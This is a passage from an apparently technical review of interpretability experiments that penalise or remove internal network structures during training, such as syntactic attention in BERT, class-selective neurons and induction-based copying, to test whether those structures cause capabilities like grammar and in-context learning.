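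Parts of a circuit may even develop because of a different strategy. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 12,800 classes of characters, each of which kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either read the label from the context or remember it. It first learned to read the label from the context using induction heads, but later lost this ability. By the end, it remembered which label belonged to the character and looked for that label in the sequence. The second-layer heads had hardly changed, but the first-layer heads now attended to the current token instead of the previous one.

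The researchers then randomised the labels, so that only learning from context could work. A new network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they fixed its second layer and output weights at the values from the end of the earlier run, even though the earlier network had stopped learning from context by then.

That earlier network had once used induction, which might have shaped its weights. Singh and colleagues therefore took weights from another network, trained on data where only remembered labels could help. Weights saved after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made learning from context possible, but earlier and later ones did not. For a limited time, then, second-layer heads that had developed for using remembered labels could also support learning from context. If clamping a component speeds up learning, this shows that the component can help a capability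 develop, but not that it formed because of that capability.

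## Penalising an internal structure during training

Singh and colleagues gave networks parts of a circuit ready-made. Researchers can also discourage a structure by adding a regulariser, a term in the loss that grows whenever the structure appears. The architecture and data stay the same, but the network has to learn its task with less of the structure than it would normally develop. Unlike ablation, this can show whether a capability develops when the structure doesn't.

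Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on BERT, the model that learns to fill in masked words.

### Attention that follows grammar

Linguists describe a sentence's grammar by linking each word to a parent, the word it depends on. In "Some birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "build". Both links help if "nests" is the masked word. As BERT trains, some of its attention heads come to specialise in one type of link, such as the one between adjectives and nouns. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measure it in three steps:

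1. For each head and each word, find the other word that shares the most attention with it, in either direction. This is the head's guess at the word's parent.
2. For each type of link, keep the head that guesses right most often.
3. Count the share of all words whose parent the chosen head gets right.

The result is the unlabelled attachment score, computed on 1,000 newspaper articles. A head can score fairly well without following grammar, because many types of grammatical link have a typical distance. For example, a head that always attends to the next word will find the parent of most adjectives. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) therefore compares heads with a baseline that always predicts the most common distance.

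To measure grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT doesn't directly assign probabilities to whole sentences, so they masked one token at a time and added up the results:

score = Σᵢ ln P(token i | all the other tokens).

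BERT gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher score. Guessing would get half of them right.

### Two events in one drop

Chen and colleagues trained three BERT models from different random starts. In all three, the loss has a steep drop "spanning 20K-30K timesteps", which could describe either how long the drop lasts or when it occurs. The attachment score jumps at the start of the drop and then levels off while the loss keeps falling. BLiMP accuracy jumps later in the same drop. On a few of the 67 BLiMP sets, accuracy declines when the structure appears.

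Biderman and colleagues cite the study as showing that the internal structure "precipitates" the learning of grammar. The order of events is consistent with that description, but also with a common cause that affects attention first and BLiMP accuracy later. Chen and colleagues tested the link by changing the loss.

### The penalty and its results

The new loss is

prediction loss + λ × Σ γ(i, j),

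where the sum covers every pair of a word i and a word j that depends on it, and

γ(i, j) = (highest attention from i to j in any head) + (highest attention from j to i in any head).

A positive λ penalises attention along grammatical links, and a negative λ rewards it. Because γ uses the highest value in any head, the network can't avoid the penalty by moving this attention to a different head. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.001 to suppress the structure. Even this small value can produce a substantial penalty, because the penalty is summed over links and a text has almost as many links as words. In a 400-word text where every link got full attention in both directions, the penalty would be about 0.001 × 400 × 2 = 0.8, nearly half of the ordinary model's prediction loss at 100,000 steps.

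The table gives averages over three runs, first at 100,000 steps and then at 300,000. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on these tasks before being tested on them.

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77, 1.55 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39, 2.17 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.74, 0.77 |
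| Penalised throughout | 2.02, 1.76 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, 1.55 | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.76 |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither the attachment score nor BLiMP accuracy ever jumped. Some grammatical ability still developed without the structure. At 100,000 steps, the penalised models were 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for the ordinary models. At 300,000 steps the figures were 12 and 25, though with standard errors of 5 points on each average. These results support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost.

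Rewarding the structure made the loss fall faster at first, but the models trained this way ended with the worst loss and GLUE scores in the table. Their BLiMP accuracy was about normal, so strengthening the structure beyond its usual level did little for grammar.

Chen and colleagues also changed when the structure appeared, by switching the penalty off at different points. The jump in BLiMP accuracy still came after the jump in the attachment score. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that forming the structure caused the improvement, but switching off the penalty also brings back anything else it had blocked, which could be the cause instead.

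### An alternative strategy

The loss of the penalised models starts to drop steeply at about step 6,000, earlier than in the ordinary models, and is briefly lower than that of both the ordinary and the rewarded models. Chen and colleagues infer that the penalised models have found an alternative strategy, which normally has to compete with grammatical attention. This strategy seems to rely on more distant words, because the penalised models improve first on long contexts and their attention is no longer concentrated on the nearest words.

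If the two strategies compete, a short period of suppression might let a model benefit from both. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the penalty after various numbers of steps. With 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed sooner afterwards and the attachment score jumped more. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77. They report this small gain as statistically significant, but they had picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, the difference was gone.

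Suppressing the structure for much longer did lasting damage. If the penalty stayed on until the alternative strategy had developed, the attachment score never jumped as it usually does, even after the penalty ended. The worst models on every measure were those whose penalty ended while the alternative strategy was developing. They spent less time under the penalty than some models that turned out better, so the amount of suppression can't explain the result, and changing the loss at a sensitive moment seems to be harmful in itself.

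### Why the best-structured models aren't the best at grammar

Among 25 published BERT models, those with higher attachment scores are not better at grammar. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, take this to mean that the strength of the structure doesn't explain how good a model's grammar ends up. Chen and colleagues report R² values of −2,821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP, but a line fitted with an intercept can't have a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, so the scatter plots are better evidence than these values.

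That can be true even if the structure is necessary, because all 25 models may have more of it than grammar requires. If BLiMP accuracy stops improving once the attachment score reaches 0.3, and the models all score between 0.4 and 0.5, a penalty that pushes the score down to 0.1 will still reduce accuracy. The models trained with a reward are consistent with this explanation, because their BLiMP accuracy jumped before the attachment score had finished rising.

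The structure might also be necessary only while the model is learning. Timkey and Linzen (2026) raise this possibility for GPT-2 in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*. They took the four heads that link verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to the wrong noun, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". On a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject), the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The heads may be left over from an earlier stage of training, or other parts of the model may carry the same information.

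### What else the penalty removes

A word's grammatical neighbours are also some of the most useful words for predicting it. From "build", BERT can infer that the masked word is probably a noun, and also that it names something one can build. Attention between the two words could support either inference, and the penalty discourages it in both cases. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that two words may have high attention between them because they have similar meanings or refer to the same thing, rather than because of grammar. The penalised models also paid less attention to nearby words in general. In Woodward's terms, the penalty may affect grammatical ability by a route that doesn't go through the structure.

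Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could affect a related factor, but they argue that it targets grammatical links so specifically that whatever matters must be the structure or something closely associated with it. Access to useful nearby words also fits that description, though few people would call it a representation of grammar.

Their own results rule out the crudest version of this objection, that the penalty made the models worse at everything. The rewarded models had normal BLiMP accuracy despite a much higher prediction loss than the penalised ones. By 300,000 steps, the penalised models had nearly caught up on GLUE but were still far behind on BLiMP. The damage is therefore fairly specific to grammar, but it could still come from losing access to particular words, since many BLiMP pairs depend on how two words relate, such as "patients" and "themselves".

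A control penalty could separate the two explanations. It would apply to word pairs that have no direct grammatical link but match the linked pairs in number, distance apart and usefulness for predicting each other. Researchers could easily match the distances by giving each sentence the links of another sentence of the same length. To match usefulness, they could mask one word of a pair and measure how much harder the other becomes to predict. They would then adjust λ until both penalties removed the same amount of attention. If the control lowered BLiMP accuracy just as much, the original result would mainly reflect lost access to useful words. If only the grammatical penalty lowered it, the case for the structure would be much stronger. Exact matching may be impossible because the most useful nearby words often have a grammatical link to the word being predicted.

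As a baseline, Timkey and Linzen repeated their intervention on 500 random sets of four heads. Only one of their two measures showed a significantly larger effect from redirecting the subject-verb heads than from redirecting random ones.

Another test would keep the penalty but supply the missing information separately, for instance by copying each word's grammatical neighbours into its vector. If grammatical ability came back, this would show that the model needs the information but not the attention pattern.

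### The same penalty in other models

Aoyama and Wilcox used a similar grammatical penalty in small two-layer models that predict the next word, and again found very low attachment scores and lower BLiMP accuracy. They also penalised the attention pattern of induction heads during training, which reduced the prefix-matching score almost to zero and lowered the token-loss difference.

Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in human reading times. People read unexpected words more slowly, and a language model's probabilities predict these delays best fairly early in training, after which the fit often gets worse. In most of their data, the best fit came at about the time when specialised heads formed. Removing heads one at a time from saved checkpoints gave no correlation that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But models trained with the grammatical penalty tended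 to fit reading times better at the end of training than ordinary models did, while the penalty on copying had mixed effects. Intervening during training can therefore detect an influence that ablating single heads misses, although the same doubt remains about what else the grammatical penalty changed.

### Neurons that prefer one class of image

Networks that classify images also develop a conspicuous structure. Many of their neurons respond much more strongly to one class, such as dogs, than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measure this as

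selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and r its average response to the rest. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5.

Earlier researchers had tested these neurons by ablation, with conflicting results. To find out whether networks need to learn selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos trained them to minimise

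classification loss + s × average selectivity,

where a positive s discourages selectivity and a negative s encourages it. They trained 20 networks at each setting, on either the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet or the 10 classes of CIFAR10.

| Network and images | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no significant change |
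| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | about 20 times | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10 times | about 1% lower |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting. In ResNet18, a strong enough reward for selectivity cut accuracy to about 25%. So networks develop more selective neurons than accuracy requires, and sometimes enough to reduce it.

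If a penalty does no harm, the network may have only hidden the structure. Suppose one neuron signals cats and another signals dogs. The network could replace them with one neuron that responds to the sum of the two signals and another that responds to the difference. Neither would be very selective, but later layers could easily recover both signals. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty had therefore removed much of the selectivity instead of just spreading it across neurons.

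They also checked whether the reward had side effects. In ResNet20, the reward left many neurons permanently inactive, which could have explained the lower accuracy. They repeated the experiment with a type of neuron that can't become stuck in this way, and accuracy still collapsed.

Chen and colleagues' penalty would benefit from a similar check. It covers only direct attention between two linked words, but information can also pass from one word to a third and from there to the other in a later layer. These indirect routes may account for some of the penalised models' remaining grammatical ability.

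### When the penalty applies

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop class-selective neurons that they don't seem to need. They trained ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell back over the next few, but it stayed high in the last layers.

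They then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In most of the early and intermediate layers, this did more damage in the first few epochs than later. But removing neurons at random did even more damage at every epoch, so selective neurons in these layers were never the most important.

The penalty gave a clearer result. Ranadive and colleagues applied it to the early and intermediate layers at s = 20, far above the level at which Leavitt and Morcos saw a benefit. When they switched it on at the start of training, accuracy was considerably lower for as long as it stayed on. The network did almost as well as an ordinary one when they waited at least one epoch before switching it on. They conclude that selectivity is critical in the first epoch.

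Calling early selectivity "critical" overstates its effect on the final outcome. When the penalty was applied for only the first four epochs, the network had made up the lost accuracy by epoch 20. At s = 1, starting the penalty immediately made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos, who also penalised selectivity from the start. A network can evidently do without much of its early selectivity, but a very strong penalty on an untrained network is harmful.

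Some of that harm may come from the penalty itself. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a loss of ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. With s = 20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6, so a large part of what training minimises at first is unrelated to classifying images. Ranadive and colleagues also noticed that networks penalised from the start gave too many of their early predictions to a few classes, although their individual neurons had become less selective. They suggest that such a network has trouble learning and overfits to those classes. A comparison with networks penalised equally strongly from the start on an unrelated property of their neurons would show how much of the damage is due to losing selectivity.

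In both BERT and ResNet-50, a structure appears abruptly while the network is improving quickly. Suppressing it at the start of training slightly helped BERT for a while but temporarily set ResNet-50 back. Ranadive and colleagues also switched the penalty on partway through training, and found that selectivity in the early and intermediate layers matters little later on. Chen and colleagues applied their penalty from the start, then either kept it on or switched it off partway. Switching it on after BLiMP accuracy had jumped would show whether BERT still needs grammatical attention once it has learned the grammar.

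## Removing the training signal for copying

Penalising an internal structure shows whether a capability depends on it only if the network can't do the same job another way. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* when they tried to train a language model without induction. They wanted to know whether a model can learn abstractive tasks from examples in its prompt without first learning to copy. They first penalised prefix matching on sequences of random repeated tokens, and the model stopped prefix matching on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text. When they computed the penalty on the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model still learned to copy. Its heads attended one position away from the usual target and picked up the information there.

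The researchers also reset a head to random weights whenever its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this produced three times as many induction heads as normal training.

A model with a low prefix-matching score may therefore still be able to copy, which is a reason for caution about Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty on the same attention pattern. Training tends to produce some way of copying as long as copying lowers the loss, so Şahin and colleagues changed what the loss rewards.

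### The masking rule

Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it completes a pair that has already occurred. For a text x, the rule drops position j if

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier position i.

The loss is the average of −ln p(correct token) over the remaining positions. For "the old cat chased the old dog", with each word as one token, the rule works like this:

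| | the | old | cat | chased | the | old | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair seen before? | – | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Counts in the loss? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Induction would predict | – | – | – | – | – | old | cat |

The second "the" stays in the loss because "chased the" is a new pair. The rule drops the second "old", the only token that an induction head would predict correctly. It keeps "dog", where an induction head would wrongly predict "cat".

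The rule removes the reward for copying and also lets a model lower its loss by making repeats less likely. This is because, wherever the loss still applies, the correct token is never one that has already followed the current token. Aoyama and colleagues define reliability as the share of repeated tokens whose next token is also the same as before. In the example, reliability is one half, because "the" is followed by "old" again but "old" is not followed by "cat" again. Reliability is zero among the tokens that count in the loss.

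Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used Pythia's architecture and settings and trained for 20,000 steps on about 40 billion tokens. HAPAX dropped 31.7% of those tokens from the loss.

### How much copying remained

To measure copying, the researchers gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. The HAPAX model also did worse on nearly all extractive tasks, in which the model must take its answer from the prompt. When asked for the first of five listed words, it was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the normal model. Choosing one of the five at random would score 20%, so the HAPAX model may have been avoiding words it had already seen.

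In the normal model, 12 of 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, during the usual early spike in scores. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, where scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made the repeated token less likely rather than copying it, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model. Those six don't meet Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head, which requires copying as well as prefix matching.

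Some prefix matching survives even when training does not reward copying. One reason is that a head has to find the earlier continuation to suppress it, so the masking rule itself gives some heads a use for prefix matching. Şahin and colleagues found another possible reason in the starting weights. They took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads are biased towards prefix matching from the start and need only previous-token information, which also has other uses in a language model.

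### Tasks whose answers have to be produced

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. In one, the model should answer "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The normal model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. If abstractive learning depended heavily on copying, the HAPAX model, which had lost two-thirds of its copying accuracy, should have done much worse.

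Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples. In one task, the model names the instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. A model can score well on this task by repeating an answer from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran every task again with examples that never included the correct answer. The table shows average percentage accuracy in both tests.

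| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about text (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

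HAPAX's small deficit in the ordinary test comes entirely from the three tasks in the second-to-last row. Without them, HAPAX leads 20.4% to 18.8%. The normal model's scores on those three tasks seem to depend mostly on repeating labels, since its average falls from 39.2% to 4.7% when the examples leave out the correct label. On the instrument task, its score falls from 23.9% to zero.

Excluding the correct answer from the examples removes the advantage of copying, but it gives HAPAX a different advantage. Every answer in these prompts follows the same punctuation, so giving an earlier answer again would repeat a pair, which HAPAX training discourages. Avoiding repeats is a good strategy when the correct answer is never among the examples. This is clearest in sentiment classification, which has only two labels. All five examples show the wrong label, so a model that avoids repeating it is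 likely to give the right one. A larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% on this task in the ordinary test and 86.7% with the correct label excluded, a difference too large for understanding of sentiment to explain.

The fairest comparison is therefore on tasks with many possible answers, where the two tests agree because the correct answer rarely appears among the examples anyway. On tasks about word forms and meanings, such as turning "walk" into "walked", HAPAX leads by more than nine points in both tests. It also leads on translation, though both models do badly there. These results are good evidence that HAPAX did not damage abstractive learning, but weaker evidence that it helped, because the normal model may lose points by repeating words from the prompt when it shouldn't. When both models continued ordinary text, the normal model soon began repeating itself, and an automated judge rated 84%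 of its continuations as not fluent.

Both models use the examples and don't rely only on what they learned about the task in training. On most tasks, five examples gave higher accuracy than one.

### Learning without the phase change

HAPAX didn't delay the abstractive ability either. In two more pairs of runs with different random seeds, the normal and HAPAX models stayed below 3% on the tasks with the correct answer excluded until about step 3,000, then improved together. The normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600.

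In the normal runs, induction heads form, the token-loss difference jumps, and abstractive ability follows some 1,400 steps later. Someone who saw only these runs would find this familiar order persuasive. But in the HAPAX runs, abstractive ability appears on the same schedule without the first two events, which more normal runs could not have revealed.

The late start may also explain an earlier puzzle. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy begins to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads appear. If prompts sometimes contain the correct answer, some of that early rise may come from the model copying it.

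### A random control, a stricter rule and a larger model

Dropping a third of the tokens also gives a model less to learn from. To check whether this alone could explain the loss of copying, Şahin and colleagues trained another model in which they dropped the same number of tokens from each text at random. The comparison is from step 5,000:

| Training | Repetition accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
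|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens dropped | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The model with random masking copies almost perfectly, so HAPAX copies poorly because of which tokens it masks, not how many. However, the researchers stopped this control at step 5,000, when abstractive ability has only begun to develop, so it can't show how well a model with the same amount of training signal would do on the 34 tasks by step 20,000. This weakens the main result only a little, because having fewer scored tokens should be a handicap and HAPAX still kept up with the normal model.

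A more serious worry is that HAPAX leaves some reward for copying between near-identical tokens. The masking rule treats "National" with and without a leading space as different tokens, but the model's embeddings of them have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In a stricter variant, Şahin and colleagues treated two tokens as equal if their similarity was above 0.3, and dropped any pair that matched an earlier pair by this criterion. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss and lowered repetition accuracy by 89% relative to the normal model.

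The stricter model did much worse on the abstractive tasks, averaging 10.9% in the ordinary test and 12.8% with the correct answer excluded. It scored zero on sentiment and on multiple-choice questions. The results vary too much between tasks to be convincing evidence that abstractive learning needs copying, although the low scores are what one would expect if it did. The stricter model named capital cities about as well as the normal one (29.1% against 29.6%), and it was the best of the three at translation, with an average of 7.9%.

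Şahin and colleagues think the threshold explains the pattern. Many related words in the same language exceed it and count as repeats, so the model loses practice at predicting them. Words from different languages usually fall below it and keep their training signal. The variant therefore removes the training signal for much besides copying. A control with 52.5% of tokens dropped at random would show how much of the damage comes from having less training signal overall.

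The main result also held in models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 52.4 billion tokens. HAPAX averaged 25.2% in the ordinary test, compared with 23.0% for normal training. With the correct answer excluded, the averages were 30.3% for HAPAX and 18.4% for normal training, and HAPAX did better on all 29 tasks that showed a significant difference, though the sentiment result makes this less impressive than it sounds.

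### What the token-loss difference measures

In the two extra seeds, the token-loss difference under normal training rose to 0.45 nats and then settled at about 0.42, much as in the 2022 models. With HAPAX, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Yet the HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks as well as the normal models.

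The reason is that Olsson and colleagues averaged the loss at each position over whatever tokens happened to be there. Later in a text, more pairs have already occurred, so more tokens complete a repeated pair. Suppose that copying could predict a share q₅₀ of the tokens at position 50 and q₅₀₀ at position 500, and that a model saves g nats on each of them by copying. Copying alone then adds

g × (q₅₀₀ − q₅₀)

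to the token-loss difference. If the shares were 5% and 30% and the saving 1.6 nats, this would come to 0.4 nats, the whole of the plateau, even if the model gained nothing from context on any other token. If a model has learned to avoid repeats, g is negative, and the token-loss difference falls as the model gets better at avoiding them.

Şahin and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the measure on texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed a repeated pair. On these texts, the jump disappeared and the normal model's gain from context grew gradually. The HAPAX model's gain was at least as large. The 2026 version of the study, retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, reports no statistically significant difference between the two.

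The token-loss difference is still a fair measure of how much a model gains from context, since repeated text is common and predicting it is a good use of context. But while subtracting the two losses cancels general improvements in prediction, it doesn't cancel improvements in copying, because there are more opportunities to copy at the later position.

The same problem affects seemingly direct evidence against the HAPAX result. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan removed or duplicated the training samples that most promote induction heads, using Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing these samples weakened the heads and in-context learning together, and duplicating them strengthened both. The researchers call this direct causal evidence that induction heads and in-context learning are linked, though they acknowledge that hidden confounders might remain.

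But their measure of in-context learning is a version of the token-loss difference, which compares the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. The influential samples are full of repetition, such as XML tags, database rows and strings of the same few letters. Training on fewer of them gives a model less practice at copying, and the measure then shows that it copies less. This is a sound causal result about copying, but it would conflict with Şahin and colleagues' findings only if the same change in the data also changed accuracy on abstractive tasks, which this experiment didn't measure.

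### How much weaker the link is

HAPAX connects the phase change to copying more firmly than timing could. When the loss no longer rewarded predicting repeated pairs, the spike in prefix matching and the jump in the token-loss difference both disappeared. But the experiment doesn't separate the heads from other ways of predicting repeats, because it removes the reward for all of them at once. In that respect, it removes repeated text as a common cause of the heads and the jump.

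The experiment tests whether abstractive learning could have developed without the circuit, and the answer depends on how strictly one takes "without". HAPAX models developed no abrupt phase change and very few strong induction heads, so abstractive learning needs neither a phase change nor many strong induction heads. But the models kept about a third of the normal repetition accuracy, which may be enough induction to get abstractive learning started. Şahin and colleagues originally concluded that copying is not essential for abstractive learning. In later versions, they say that the link is weaker than researchers had supposed, which describes the result better because the models can still copy.

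HAPAX also targets only exact copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy single tokens, from concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Translating words depends on the concept-level heads. A French word and its English translation don't form a repeated pair, so HAPAX still rewards the model for linking them. Concept-level heads and function-vector heads both developed about as strongly in the HAPAX model as in the normal one, and the HAPAX model needed its function-vector heads for abstractive tasks. If "induction" includes concept-level heads, then abstractive learning may still depend on it.

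The detailed comparison also rests on one seed. Two extra seeds, run with different hardware and numerical precision, support the result. Their normal models had eight and nine heads above 80%, compared with one and two in their HAPAX counterparts. But the same group carried out all of these runs, so an independent replication would be useful. Training also lasted only 20,000 steps, compared with 143,000 for the official Pythia models, so these runs would not reveal a dependence that appears only late in training.

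Both billion-parameter models scored below 10% on 14 of the 34 tasks in the ordinary test. The normal model, for instance, translated 1.7% of Polish words correctly, and the HAPAX model 2.2%. Tasks that neither model can do provide no evidence about what the ability requires. The case for HAPAX rests mainly on tasks that both models could do reasonably well, such as forming past tenses and plurals, changing capitalization and naming capital cities. More difficult kinds of abstractive learning might still depend on copying.

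### Other ways to change the data

Dropping tokens from the loss works here because the models are trained from scratch. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar test on models that had already been trained. It studies pairs of phrases with similar structure in the same text, another possible source of few-shot learning. Excluding these phrases from further training would have failed, because the models would have kept any ability they had already learned from them. The researchers instead replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, so that following the pattern gave wrong predictions and the models could unlearn it. This is a stronger intervention than exclusion, and HAPAX resembles it more than its description suggests, because copying also increases the loss on the tokens that HAPAX keeps.

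Wang and Murfet call their method of reweighting tokens patterning, and unlike HAPAX, it can strengthen a circuit as well as suppress it. It treats a network's response to its data as a set of linear equations. Let h be the weights given to the training tokens, and μ a list of measurements with one entry for each attention head, which records how freely that head's weights can vary without raising the loss. For small changes,

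dμ = χ dh,

where each entry of the matrix χ gives the effect of one token on one head. Having estimated χ, they solve the equations in the other direction,

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

to find the smallest reweighting that should produce a chosen change in the heads. (χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which stands in for an ordinary inverse when χ doesn't have one.) For the induction circuit, the solution was mostly to change the weight of repeated pairs, which is how they hastened the circuit or almost prevented it. Giving these pairs a weight of zero is close to HAPAX, although Wang and Murfet arrived at it by measuring the network and Şahin and colleagues by reasoning about what an induction head can predict.

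Setting the weight to zero affected induction, but it also somewhat changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. This is a problem for using patterning as a causal test, because a capability that changed along with the circuit might depend on one of these other responses.

Wang and Murfet measured very little about capability. They compared the loss on ordinary text for one model at each setting. Loss was highest when repeated pairs had no weight, as expected given how common those pairs are, and the loss curves mostly separated around the time the induction circuit normally forms. The normally trained model had the lowest loss. The models with a higher weight on repeats predicted ordinary text slightly worse, even though their induction heads formed earlier. So a stronger circuit doesn't guarantee a better model, at least when it comes from distorting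 what training rewards.

They ran no few-shot tasks, and a model with 3 million parameters could hardly have done abstractive ones. The obvious next experiment is to make the circuit form earlier in a model large enough to learn such tasks and see whether abstractive ability also arrives early. HAPAX suggests it would not. One obstacle is computation, since even in the small model, estimating how the heads respond to each token took about 500 times as much as training.
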